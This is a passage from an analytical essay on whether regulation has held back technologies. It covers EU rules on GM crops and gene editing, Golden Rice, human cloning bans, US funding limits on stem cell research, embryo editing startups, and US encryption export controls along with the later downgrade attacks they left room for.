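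The GM crops that survived are those with markets large enough to justify the cost of approval. MAFF's *ＧＭ農作物の栽培面積の推移*, a summary by Japan's agriculture ministry, shows soya, maize, cotton and oilseed rape covering 99% of the world's GM area in 2025. Market size would have pushed companies towards these crops even without regulation, so the rules strengthened an existing tendency. Regulation also strengthened the position of the handful of large companies that dominate the business, though patents and mergers contributed too. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had long campaigned for the EU to judge plants by their genetic characteristics, so the large companies were not defending costly approval as a barrier against smaller rivals.

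Some work on GM crops left Europe. The German chemical company BASF waited more than a decade for permission to grow a GM potato for industrial starch. It received permission in 2010, but gave up on the potato in 2012 and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, blaming a lack of acceptance in Europe. Researchers in Spain now notify the authorities of very few open-field trials, which Guerrero attributes to the slim chance of ever selling the resulting crops.

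### Mutation breeding as a way round the rules

Breeders can also create new traits by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals that cause random mutations, then keeping the few plants that turn out well. They have registered more than 3,000 varieties bred this way. The EU's 2001 directive counts the method as genetic modification but exempts it because of its long record of safe use. The resulting plants need no GMO risk assessment or label, and organic farmers may grow them.

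Companies have used the exemption to sell a trait that Europeans resisted in GM form. Clearfield oilseed rape tolerates a group of herbicides because of mutations in one of its own genes, and farmers in several European countries grow it. In North America, most herbicide-tolerant rape is GM. It is hard to say how many breeders the rules pushed towards mutation breeding, because the method is much older than the rules and Clearfield crops sell in North America too.

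The exemption makes little sense as a safety measure. In *Safety of Genetically Engineered Foods* (2004), the American National Academies judged that mutation breeding was more likely than gene transfer to have unintended effects, because it alters many genes at once. A rule based on method can steer developers away from the more precise technique. If the concern is herbicide use, the rule also misses herbicide-tolerant crops made by mutation breeding.

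### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the usual example of a life-saving crop that regulation held up. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced it in 2000, after adding genes that make rice grains produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children annually, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Companies that held relevant patents let poor farmers use the rice royalty-free.

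Potrykus wrote in *Nature* in 2010 that Golden Rice had been ready in the laboratory by 1999, and he blamed the delay on rules that single out genetic engineering. But the first version contained only about 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids per gram, and the company Syngenta did not produce one with up to 37 until 2005. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that Asian farmers wanted. When Indian researchers bred one of the main candidates into a popular local variety, the plants were stunted and had small heads of grain, because the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes.

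Developers applied for approval of Golden Rice in the Philippines and Bangladesh in 2017. The Philippines approved it as food in 2019 and allowed farmers to grow it in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in April 2024. Bangladesh went years without deciding. Regulation and litigation therefore account for most of the delay since 2017, and for a smaller, disputed part of the delay before then. Potrykus has a fair point about the early years. Regulators approve one insertion of DNA at a time, so developers must choose a single version early and collect years of data on it, and a bad choice can waste that work.

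In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), Wesseler and Zilberman estimated that the delay had deprived India of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in a decade. They treated the rice as available from about 2000, which the breeding record contradicts. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the rice was late mainly because it was not yet good enough, and that activists had little to do with it. Vitamin capsules and fortified food were also substitutes for the rice, and helped cut vitamin A deficiency among young children in the Philippines from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008. But capsules have to reach every child repeatedly, whereas farmers can save seed, so later delays probably did cause a loss, though a much smaller one than Wesseler and Zilberman estimated.

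### What caution cost Europe

Estimates for Europe also depend on researchers' assumptions. Park and colleagues (2011) calculated in *The Impact of the EU Regulatory Constraint of Transgenic Crops on Farm Income* that European farmers were losing between €443 million and €929 million a year. A pooled analysis of 147 studies, cited by de Grazia, Rada and Graff in *Diffusion of Genetically Modified Crop Technology*, found average gains of 22% in yield and 68% in profit, with larger gains in poorer countries.

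Comparisons of whole countries show less benefit from GM seed. Heinemann and colleagues (2014) found that maize yields in Western Europe had kept pace with those in the American Midwest without it. European farmers had a close substitute in good conventional varieties and insecticides. Their countries are rich enough to bear the remaining loss, which helps explain how the restriction has lasted for more than 25 years while GM crops spread widely in the Americas.

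Some researchers argue that restricting GM crops also harms the environment. Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim (2022) estimated that growing them in the EU would cut emissions by the equivalent of 7.5% of the EU's agricultural total, mostly because higher yields would spare land elsewhere. That assumption is doubtful, because higher yields can also make it more profitable to clear land. Brazil's soya area grew by 13.3 million hectares between 2018 and 2024, and Inf'OGM says that much of the new planting was in the Cerrado, a vast savanna.

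### The European reform of 2026

Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR let a breeder change DNA at a chosen spot, often without leaving any DNA from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that organisms made with mutation techniques developed mostly after 2001 did not qualify for the exemption that covered older methods such as radiation. A gene-edited plant with one altered letter of DNA then had to go through the full approval process, while a plant with the same change produced by radiation did not. The rule was difficult to enforce because laboratories cannot tell the two plants apart.

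On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that sorts edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that breeders could also have obtained by conventional means, and exempts them from the GMO laws. European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) sets the limits:

- An edit may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, or delete any number.
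- A breeder may make at most three such edits in any protein-coding sequence.
- A breeder may insert longer stretches of DNA only if they come from plants that could cross with the crop, and normally only if they do not break up an existing gene.
- A plant may have up to 20 changes for each copy of its genome, so up to 40 in maize, which has two copies, and 120 in bread wheat, which has six.

Category 2 covers other edited plants and keeps them under GMO rules, with risk assessment, labels and each country's right to refuse cultivation. Plants with genes from species that could not cross with the crop, including nearly all of today's commercial GM crops, stay under the old laws. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no such route.

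Food from the exempt Category 1 plants will not be labelled, so manufacturers will not have the reason to remove these ingredients that they had with earlier GM ingredients. Sacks of Category 1 seed must be labelled "NGT-1", and a public database will list the varieties. Organic farmers may not use either category, but accidental traces of Category 1 plants will not breach the organic rules, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026).

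Critics dispute that the exempt plants are equivalent to conventional ones. Robinson and Antoniou (2026), in *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, call the criteria inadequate, and Inf'OGM argued that some plants qualifying under the Commission's original proposal would take billions of years to arise by selection. They are right that nobody would get 20 chosen edits in one plant by chance. But an improbable combination is not necessarily dangerous, and the EU has never asked for a risk assessment of the many unplanned mutations in irradiated crops.

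The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission, which must first settle what evidence breeders have to submit. Until then, edited plants remain under the existing GMO rules. The law also excludes two traits from Category 1, herbicide tolerance and production of a known insecticide, the two that made GM crops a commercial success in the Americas. The EU is steering breeders towards other goals, such as resistance to disease and drought. The exclusion applies only to the new techniques, so a breeder who produces herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape by soaking seeds in a mutagen will still need no GMO approval, while one who makes the same change with CRISPR will need it.

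## Bans and funding limits: human cloning and embryonic stem cells

European rules let companies apply to sell genetically modified crops, but many governments made cloning people a crime before anyone knew how to do it. No credible report of a cloned child has appeared in the 30 years since the birth of Dolly the sheep. This may reflect restraint, or only that the technique works badly and few people want it. A milder American rule limited federal money for embryonic stem cell research and held scientists back for only a few years.

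### How cloning works and how often it fails

To clone an animal, a biologist replaces the nucleus of an egg with that of a body cell from the animal they want to copy, then stimulates the egg to divide. A surrogate mother carries the embryo. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* reports that this procedure, called nuclear transfer, first succeeded in 1952, with frog embryos. A body cell has shut down many of the genes that an embryo needs. Substances in the egg can reactivate these genes, but often incompletely, and most cloned embryos die.

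Dolly, born in 1996, was the only lamb to come from 277 eggs. Of those eggs, 29 became embryos that the scientists transferred to ewes, so the success rate was 0.4% per egg or 3.4% per transferred embryo. Published rates vary partly because researchers start counting at different points. Samiec (2024), in *Molecular Mechanisms of Somatic Cell Cloning and Other Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, counts from the egg and puts the rate at 0.1 to 5% across the 25 mammal species cloned. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* gives live birth rates of 1 to 3% for most mammals and 5 to 20% for cattle.

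Primates were especially difficult to clone. According to *Embryo-Engineered Nonhuman Primate Models*, a Chinese team cloned two macaques from fetal cells in 2018, using substances that loosen the packing of DNA and so make silent genes easier to reactivate. Two more monkeys that the team cloned from adult cells died soon after birth. In *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) reported transferring 325 cloned embryos into 65 surrogates to get five babies.

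At that rate, one human birth would take 65 embryos and 13 surrogate mothers. A round of fertility treatment yields 10 to 20 eggs, so women would need four to seven rounds even if every egg became an embryo. Most of the surrogates would not have a baby, and some would miscarry.

### The bans

UNESCO declared in November 1997 that countries should not permit reproductive cloning, meaning cloning to produce a child. Two months later the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on the subject for signature. The treaty, *Human Rights and Biomedicine (Additional Protocol)* (1998), prohibits any attempt to create a person genetically identical to another, living or dead. It binds only countries that ratify it. Denmark signed on the first day but has not ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention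 for the Protection of Human Rights*, and Britain and Germany never joined the parent convention. Several governments passed their own laws instead. Under a British Act of 2001, anyone who places a cloned embryo in a woman can go to prison for up to ten years.

A worldwide treaty failed even though almost nobody defended reproductive cloning. From 2001 the UN argued over whether to ban only reproductive cloning or also research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo to obtain its cells and never put it in a womb. Countries that wanted a total ban, led by the United States, had more votes but never a broad consensus, as the Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005) reported. The General Assembly instead passed the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005), which has no legal force, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all human cloning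 "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity, a phrase that each government can interpret as it likes. Britain voted against it, and its delegate complained that the Assembly had missed its chance to outlaw reproductive cloning, according to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning*.

Congress divided over the same question, so the United States has no federal ban. The New Atlantis' *Appendix* counts seven states that prohibit both kinds of cloning and ten that prohibit only the reproductive kind. A Louisiana law provided for up to ten years in prison and a $10 million fine, according to the Guttmacher Institute. The FDA has also claimed that its general powers let it stop anyone who tries to clone a person, but no court has ruled on this claim.

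### Why nobody has cloned a person

Law cannot be the whole explanation for the absence of a confirmed human clone, because most American states never banned cloning and private money was available. A rich customer could also have hired a clinic in a country without a ban. Some people tried to clone a human, or said they had. In 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced any evidence.

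Professional disapproval probably mattered more, since cloning takes skilled embryologists who depend on colleagues, hospitals and grants. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning in March 1997, within days of the news about Dolly. In Relias Media's *Twinning/cloning laws are more regulated elsewhere*, the political scientist Andrea Bonnicksen argues that when the government withholds money, the public concludes that the work is unworthy, and most scientists err on the side of caution. In the 1970s, grant conditions similarly influenced companies they did not bind. But scientists' disapproval is hard to separate from the danger of the procedure. A doctor who implanted cloned embryos at the success rates seen in monkeys would risk many women's health for one baby, who might be ill.

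Animal cloning helps to separate these causes, because it is legal in the United States and carries much less stigma. In 2008 the FDA concluded that meat and milk from cloned cattle, pigs and goats were as safe as any other. Even without a ban, cloning still accounts for a tiny part of livestock breeding, because it has a high failure rate and farmers have a good substitute. In *Successful cloning of an adult breeding boar*, Chinese researchers transferred 1,187 cloned embryos into four sows and got six piglets, all healthy. A farmer who wants the offspring of a good boar can buy its semen cheaply instead.

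Breeders clone polo ponies and prize bulls, and some owners pay around $50,000 to clone a dead dog. If only cost and failure had held human cloning back, we would expect at least a few clones of rich people or of children who had died. The absence of confirmed cases suggests that law and taboo stopped the few people who would have gone ahead, while danger and weak demand kept their number low. Nobody knows how well law and taboo would have held back a safe procedure that many people wanted.

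### Is one generation too short to count?

Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning has been feasible for only about a generation and would take many decades to give a country an advantage over its rivals. The period in which a competent team could reasonably have hoped to produce a human baby may be even shorter, closer to ten years than thirty. Scientists first obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo in 2013 and first cloned a monkey from a body cell in 2018.

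Their point about slow rewards is sound for governments. A cloned child takes about 20 years to grow up and shares only the genes of the person copied, not their education or experience, so a state that held back lost little. The point is much weaker for families, because a couple who could not otherwise have a genetically related child would have one in nine months and would not care about national advantage.

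In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, shows how quickly people take up a reproductive technology that they want. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and within 30 years there were more than three million. One generation is therefore long enough to show that private demand did not overcome the obstacles to cloning. We can learn little from cloning about a technology that would give a country an advantage within a few years, and Barnett and colleagues are right on that narrower point.

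### American limits on stem cell money

The dispute over research cloning was largely about embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Scientists obtain them from embryos a few days old, usually destroying the embryo. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. He used money from the biotechnology company Geron because Congress had barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos.

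In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a compromise that allowed federal money to pay for work on existing embryonic stem cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory), but not for making or studying new ones. These limits did not apply to private or state money. The policy gave the field its first clear route to federal funding, but most of the approved lines had been grown with mouse cells, which contaminated them and made them poor candidates for treating patients.

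Furman and colleagues also measured year by year how far American stem cell research had slipped relative to work in other countries, using research on RNA interference as a control. The shortfall was about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, they could no longer distinguish American output from the expected level.

The drop in 2001 came too early for the new rule to have caused it, since experiments take six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze applications for stem cell grants. The size of the American shortfall also depends on the control group. When they compared embryonic stem cells with other kinds of stem cell, the shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003. They regard this as a poor control because scientists could switch from one to the other,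 but such switching should have made the gap look wider. The narrower gap suggests either that American stem cell research was slipping in general, or that the policy also hurt laboratories that used both kinds of cell.

Output fell by about 33% at the 25 leading American universities and 46% at other institutions, and only the leading universities recovered almost completely. They could raise private money. By 2006 the Harvard Stem Cell Institute, founded two years earlier, had about $50 million from donors. It had to keep donor-funded work physically separate from federally funded work, so some professors ran two laboratories. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001, while the number by Americans alone fell much more. Collaborators in countries such as Britain, Israel and Singapore could work with new cell lines. Most state funding arrived after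 the recovery had begun.

President Obama lifted the funding limits in March 2009. They had slowed American work for a few years and concentrated it in rich universities, but the research continued. A funding condition does little to stop scientists who disagree with it and can find money elsewhere, and a field that promises cures attracts donors more easily than most.

### Stem cells without embryos

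Meanwhile, a laboratory in Japan was making embryos less necessary for stem cell research. Cloning had shown that an egg could return an adult nucleus to its early state, and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University wanted to know which genes could do the same without the egg. He and his colleague Kazutoshi Takahashi used viruses to carry 24 genes that are active in embryonic stem cells into mouse skin cells, then left out one gene at a time to find which were needed. In 2006 they reported that four of the genes were enough to make skin cells behave much like embryonic stem cells.

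In November 2007 Yamanaka's group and Thomson's reported reprogrammed human cells on the same day, an example of the simultaneous discovery that supporters of the inevitability claim emphasise. Reprogrammed cells carry a patient's own genes, which had been the main attraction of research cloning, and making them requires no eggs or embryos. Many laboratories switched to them, but researchers went on using embryonic cells as well, because one of the four genes can cause cancer and reprogrammed cells sometimes keep traces of their former type.

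The American limits should not be credited with this invention, because Yamanaka worked under Japanese rules and American researchers had largely recovered by the time human reprogrammed cells appeared. The limits may have increased interest in his results. The new cells removed much of the reason for research cloning, the issue that had blocked a UN treaty, but countries have not resumed negotiations.

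### The first children with edited genes

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants inherit, is a better test of the taboo than cloning because far more edited embryos than cloned ones survive and the child is related to both parents. The Guardian (2026) reports that no country allows it and that 70 have laws against it. The Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine bars any attempt to alter the genes of descendants. Since 2015, the US Congress has attached a rider to its spending bills that forbids the FDA from considering trials involving edited embryos.

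In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos. He had used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers in his experiment had HIV and the mothers did not. The Globe Post (2018) pointed out that the fathers' infections were under control, so the risk to the babies was negligible, and that doctors already had reliable ways to prevent transmission. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

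The taboo did not stop He, but it seems to have deterred others. No other team is known to have started such a pregnancy in the eight years since. An MIT Technology Review account argued that the pace of research had made the birth of a gene-edited baby inevitable, and that another would follow somewhere. This may well prove right, but one case, which led to prison and disgrace for He, is weak evidence that such births are inevitable.

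Technical problems also discourage imitators. CRISPR can cut DNA in the wrong place, and it often edits only some of an embryo's cells. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so they cannot be sure about the rest. Base editing, a newer method that rewrites single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, reduces the errors. In 2026, two teams reported using it on human embryos. Dieter Egli of Columbia University, who led one of the studies, said the method was not ready for patients.

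### Companies that want to edit embryos

Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes three American startups that were considering edited pregnancies in 2025. Bootstrap Bio advertises editing for intelligence as well as health. Preventive says it wants to find out whether editing can safely correct serious inherited disease. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics the same month and promised to work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics was still testing its method on cells in the lab in September.

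Tie's view of restraint is the title of a profile by Kleeman (2026), *'There is no way to stop this'*. Like the founders of Mechanize, she has a commercial reason to say so. The medical demand for embryo editing is small. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so they need editing only if every embryo would inherit the disease, for example when both parents have cystic fibrosis. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders that estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. Thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa may be in this position because all their embryos would inherit sickle cell disease, but few could pay a startup's prices.

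Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded another company, Nucleostream, showed a slide at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley describing heritable modification as "only for enhancement", and said that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Many genes influence intelligence, each slightly, so editing a few would probably achieve little. If such editing ever worked, though, demand could be much greater than it has been for cloning, and parents who disliked the idea might feel they had to keep up.

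Some companies may go abroad. Berry suggested that a well-funded team could produce a pregnancy overseas within 12 to 24 months, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had considered the United Arab Emirates. Preventive told NewsNation that it does only preclinical research. Berry's estimate covers only how soon someone could try. Three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy estimated in 2025 that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade, though they also have an interest, because a scandal over edited babies could damage the treatments their members sell.

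Inside the United States, Tie hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. These laws let patients take treatments that the FDA has not approved, but legislators wrote most of them for people who are already seriously ill, and it is doubtful that an embryo qualifies. Patents are another obstacle. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and other CRISPR tools, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes, so a company would need to use a different tool or work in a country where the patents do not apply.

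The federal rider lapses unless Congress renews it in each year's spending bill. Before it closed, Manhattan Genomics campaigned to revise the rider, and people at the Berkeley meeting discussed repealing it. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, thinks the rider has allowed time for a public debate that scientists have become less willing to hold. If Congress let it expire, a company could ask the FDA to allow a trial, and the agency would have to decide on safety grounds whether to permit a pregnancy that nearly every scientific body has so far opposed.

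## Export controls: encryption

Unlike a ban on cloning, an export control lets people at home use a technology but tries to keep it from foreigners. American intelligence agencies depended on reading foreign messages, so until 2000 the United States controlled exports of strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The controls did little to stop determined foreigners from getting strong encryption, but for about five years they kept it out of the software that most people used. Some of the weak encryption that companies built to comply was still running on web servers 15 years after the controls ended.

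### What key length means

A key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits. An eavesdropper who knows how an encryption program works but does not have the key can try every possible key in turn. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. For the two lengths that mattered most in the 1990s, the totals are

2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12

2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38

A machine that tests a trillion keys a second could try every 40-bit key in 1.1 seconds. Trying every 128-bit key would take it about 10^19 years, several hundred million times the age of the universe. Computers in the 1990s were much slower, but 40-bit keys were weak even then. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message that Netscape's web browser had encrypted with a 40-bit key.

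The calculation applies to a secret key that both sides already share. Strangers on the internet first have to agree on one, usually with public-key encryption. A website publishes a key that anyone can use to lock a message, but only the site can unlock it. An attacker can break a public key by solving a mathematical problem, such as finding the two prime numbers multiplied to make it. This is much faster than guessing the key, so public keys have to be longer than secret keys. In the 1990s, a 512-bit public key was weak and a 1,024-bit one was strong.

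### The American rules

The United States put encryption on its list of munitions in 1954, when hardly anyone but governments used it. In the 1970s, banks and computer companies began to need encryption, and academics invented public-key encryption. Vermeer recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding encryption research. After a public dispute over a warning that a scientific conference might break the arms export rules, the NSA negotiated limits with universities on its review of their papers. Vermeer credits this agreement with the early success of the controls, and thinks they later failed partly because software companies felt shut out of the decisions.

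Exporters of strong encryption needed a State Department licence, as arms exporters did. In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed on quick export approval for products with 40-bit keys, so Netscape made two versions of its browser. The American version typically used 128-bit secret keys and 1,024-bit public keys, while the international version used 40-bit secret keys and 512-bit public keys. Downloading the American version was so inconvenient that most Americans used the international one too.

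Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. It appeared on the internet in 1991 and quickly spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years on suspicion of exporting a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Barnett and colleagues list "prosecuting developers" among the government's tactics, but Zimmermann's case, the best known, never went beyond an investigation.

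The Clinton administration also tried to make strong encryption acceptable to the police. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two federal agencies would each hold half of another key, and with legal authority they could combine the halves to let investigators listen. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that a user could disable the police access and keep the encryption. Few people bought phones with the chip, and foreigners had little reason to want a phone that the American government could tap.

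Clinton's executive order *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control. The White House (1996) said it made the change because encryption was increasingly used to protect private communications and because the market was valuable to the American economy. But the order kept strict controls and exempted encryption from the usual legal requirement that officials consider whether foreigners could buy the same product elsewhere. The government also let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to add, by the end of 1998, a way for officials to recover the keys. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one, but in July 1998 a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, found one in less than three days with a machine that cost about $250,000.

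### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence for his academic paper, the program, and even instructions in plain English. He sued and won in the district court. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit agreed in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) that the rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

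The government argued that it was regulating what a program does, and that the ideas in it were incidental. The judges replied that source code is written for people to read as well as for machines to run, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas, as economists use graphs. Officials had unlimited discretion to refuse a licence. The 90-day limit on their decisions no longer applied once they referred a case to the president, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The rules also exempted printed code but covered the same code on a floppy disk. Zimmermann's supporters had already used this gap by publishing PGP's source code as a book, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a computer.

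This ruling is less decisive than its reputation. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the court withdrew it later in 1999 after agreeing to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before any rehearing took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), about a law professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website, the Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected speech. But it added that national security could outweigh that protection, and sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether it did. No appeals court ruling that the controls were unconstitutional remained in force.

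### Why the government gave way

The White House announced the new policy in September 1999, and it took effect the following January. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), American companies could sell encryption of any key length to private buyers in almost any country after a technical review. They could ship 30 days after applying unless officials objected. Programmers could post free source code online if they told the government where it was. Most sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, and the embargo on seven states, including Iran and North Korea, remained.

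Software is hard to stop at a border because copying it costs almost nothing, and a copy works as well as the original. One leaked copy of PGP could supply the whole world, whereas customs officers can at least intercept shipments of AI chips or uranium. Vermeer concludes that governments should be wary of any policy that relies on controlling the distribution of software, including the trained parameters of AI models.

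Foreigners could also write their own encryption software. Two Australian programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, released a free software library in the mid-1990s that gave web servers full-strength encryption, and another Australian program, Fortify, upgraded the international version of Netscape's browser to 128-bit encryption. Leaks and foreign competition made the controls less useful, but were not enough by themselves to make the government drop them. Clinton conceded in 1996 that foreign equivalents might exist, and the controls lasted another three years.

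The growth of online commerce did more to change the politics. Foreign customers would not trust a bank or shop whose security a student could break, so the government made exceptions, first for banks and later for online merchants, insurers and health care. In doing so, it admitted that 40-bit encryption was too weak to protect anything valuable. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

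Competition from Europe influenced the details of the American rules. Companies worried that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries. In the January rule, the government promised that American exporters would not lose out. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration removed the 30-day wait for sales to the EU and eight other countries, and let companies sell to those governments on the same terms as to private buyers.

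The courts probably affected the timing more than the outcome. The administration announced its new policy four months after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, and the policy let people post source code freely, which resolved the complaint behind Bernstein's and Junger's lawsuits. But the ruling treated source code as speech and did not extend that protection to finished programs, which were most of what companies sold, so companies could not have relied on it to sell browsers abroad.

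### How long the controls delayed strong encryption

The length of the delay depended on who wanted the encryption. Anyone abroad willing to install PGP had strong encryption for email almost as soon as Americans did. Foreign banks could offer their customers 128-bit connections from about 1997, roughly two years after Netscape began selling secure browsers in the United States. Ordinary users of American browsers abroad waited about five years, from 1995 until 2000, or longer if they kept their old software.

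Comparing foreigners with Americans would understate the effect of the controls, because most Americans were using the weak version too. Vermeer cites evidence that the controls slowed the adoption of encryption and weakened computer security in the United States, and some evidence that they cost American software companies sales. Their benefit is harder to judge. Intelligence agencies presumably read messages they would otherwise have missed, but the number and importance of those messages are secret.

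Barnett and colleagues give five years for the collapse, which is fair for the fight over the Clipper chip and web browsers, but the controls were much older. They lasted more than two decades after civilian demand for encryption appeared. They worked while that demand came mostly from large companies, which apply for licences and have a lot to lose by breaking the rules. They failed within a few years after millions of people came to need encryption and could download it. Strong encryption did spread to almost everyone, which partly supports the inevitability claim, but the rules also changed its form in a lasting way.

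### Weak encryption that outlived the rules

A browser and a web server begin a secure connection by agreeing on an encryption method that both support. Servers had to work with the international browsers, so programmers built the weak "export" modes into SSL, the system for securing web connections, and into its successor, TLS. Server operators were usually advised to support every mode so that every visitor could connect. Most left the export modes on after 2000, when there was no longer a legal reason for them.

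In 2015 and 2016 researchers found three ways to exploit the export-grade encryption that software still supported. In the FREAK attack, someone who controls part of the network between a browser and a server tricks them into using a 512-bit export key, which by then cost about $100 to break. Logjam forces a similar downgrade in Diffie–Hellman, another method of agreeing on a secret key. In DROWN (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016), an attacker uses a server's support for a 1995 version of SSL to decrypt modern connections.

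When the researchers announced each attack, they scanned the internet to count the servers at risk. The FREAK figures come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), the Logjam figures from Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), and the DROWN figures from Adrian's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016). A "trusted" server is one whose identity certificate browsers accept.

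| Attack | Announced | Trusted web servers | Million most popular sites | All secure web servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 36.7% | 9.6% | 26.3% |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 3.4% | 8.4% | not given |
| DROWN | March 2016 | 22% | 25% | 33% |

The table shows how many servers an attacker could have targeted, but the scans could not detect actual attacks. A FREAK attack also required a browser with a particular bug. The DROWN figure is so high because many servers share keys. Only 17% of secure web servers still supported the old version of SSL, but an attacker could also target a server that no longer supported it if another machine with the same key still did.

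Server operators fixed FREAK quickly. Within a week the share of trusted servers at risk had fallen to 6.5%, and a year later it was 1.8%. DROWN was harder to fix, and 28% of all secure web servers were still at risk more than three weeks after the announcement. Adrian told Threatpost that FREAK and Logjam needed only a settings change, but an operator dealing with DROWN might have to find forgotten software on a different machine, perhaps in another country.

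Adrian says that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the export rules before engineers wrote the 1996 version of SSL. He is right that without the rules, nobody would have had a reason to build a deliberately weak mode. But the danger in 2015 also came from programmers' mistakes in the browsers, operators who kept obsolete software running, and serious flaws in the 1995 version of SSL.

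The practice extended beyond web servers. In 2023 researchers reported weaknesses in TETRA, a radio system used by police and emergency services in many countries. Vermeer links these weaknesses to export-grade encryption. TETRA is a European standard, so American rules alone cannot explain the weaknesses. Governments elsewhere also wanted weaker encryption for foreign buyers.

### Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery

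Barnett and colleagues mention another failed export control, Britain's ban on selling industrial machinery abroad. In 1774 Parliament banned exports of tools for making cotton and linen, and in 1781 it extended the ban to plans and models. Skilled workers could not legally emigrate until 1824, and the ban on machinery lasted until 1843.

People carried the technology out of Britain anyway. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789 and rebuilt its spinning machines from memory in Rhode Island. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills around 1811 and then built a power loom in Massachusetts with a mechanic's help. Smugglers shipped machines to the Continent in parts.

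The laws probably slowed the spread of these machines, but it is hard to say by how much. Richard Arkwright patented his spinning machine in 1769, and Slater's were running by the end of 1790, about 21 years later. The United States also had little capital and few mechanics in that period, and was at war with Britain for eight years of it. Moses Brown, the merchant who hired Slater, already owned spinning machines that his workers could not get to run properly. A smuggled machine was of limited use without someone who knew how to build, adjust and repair it, and the ban on emigration made such people scarcer. Copying a computer program takes much less expertise, which is one reason the American controls on encryption gave way faster once the internet arrived.

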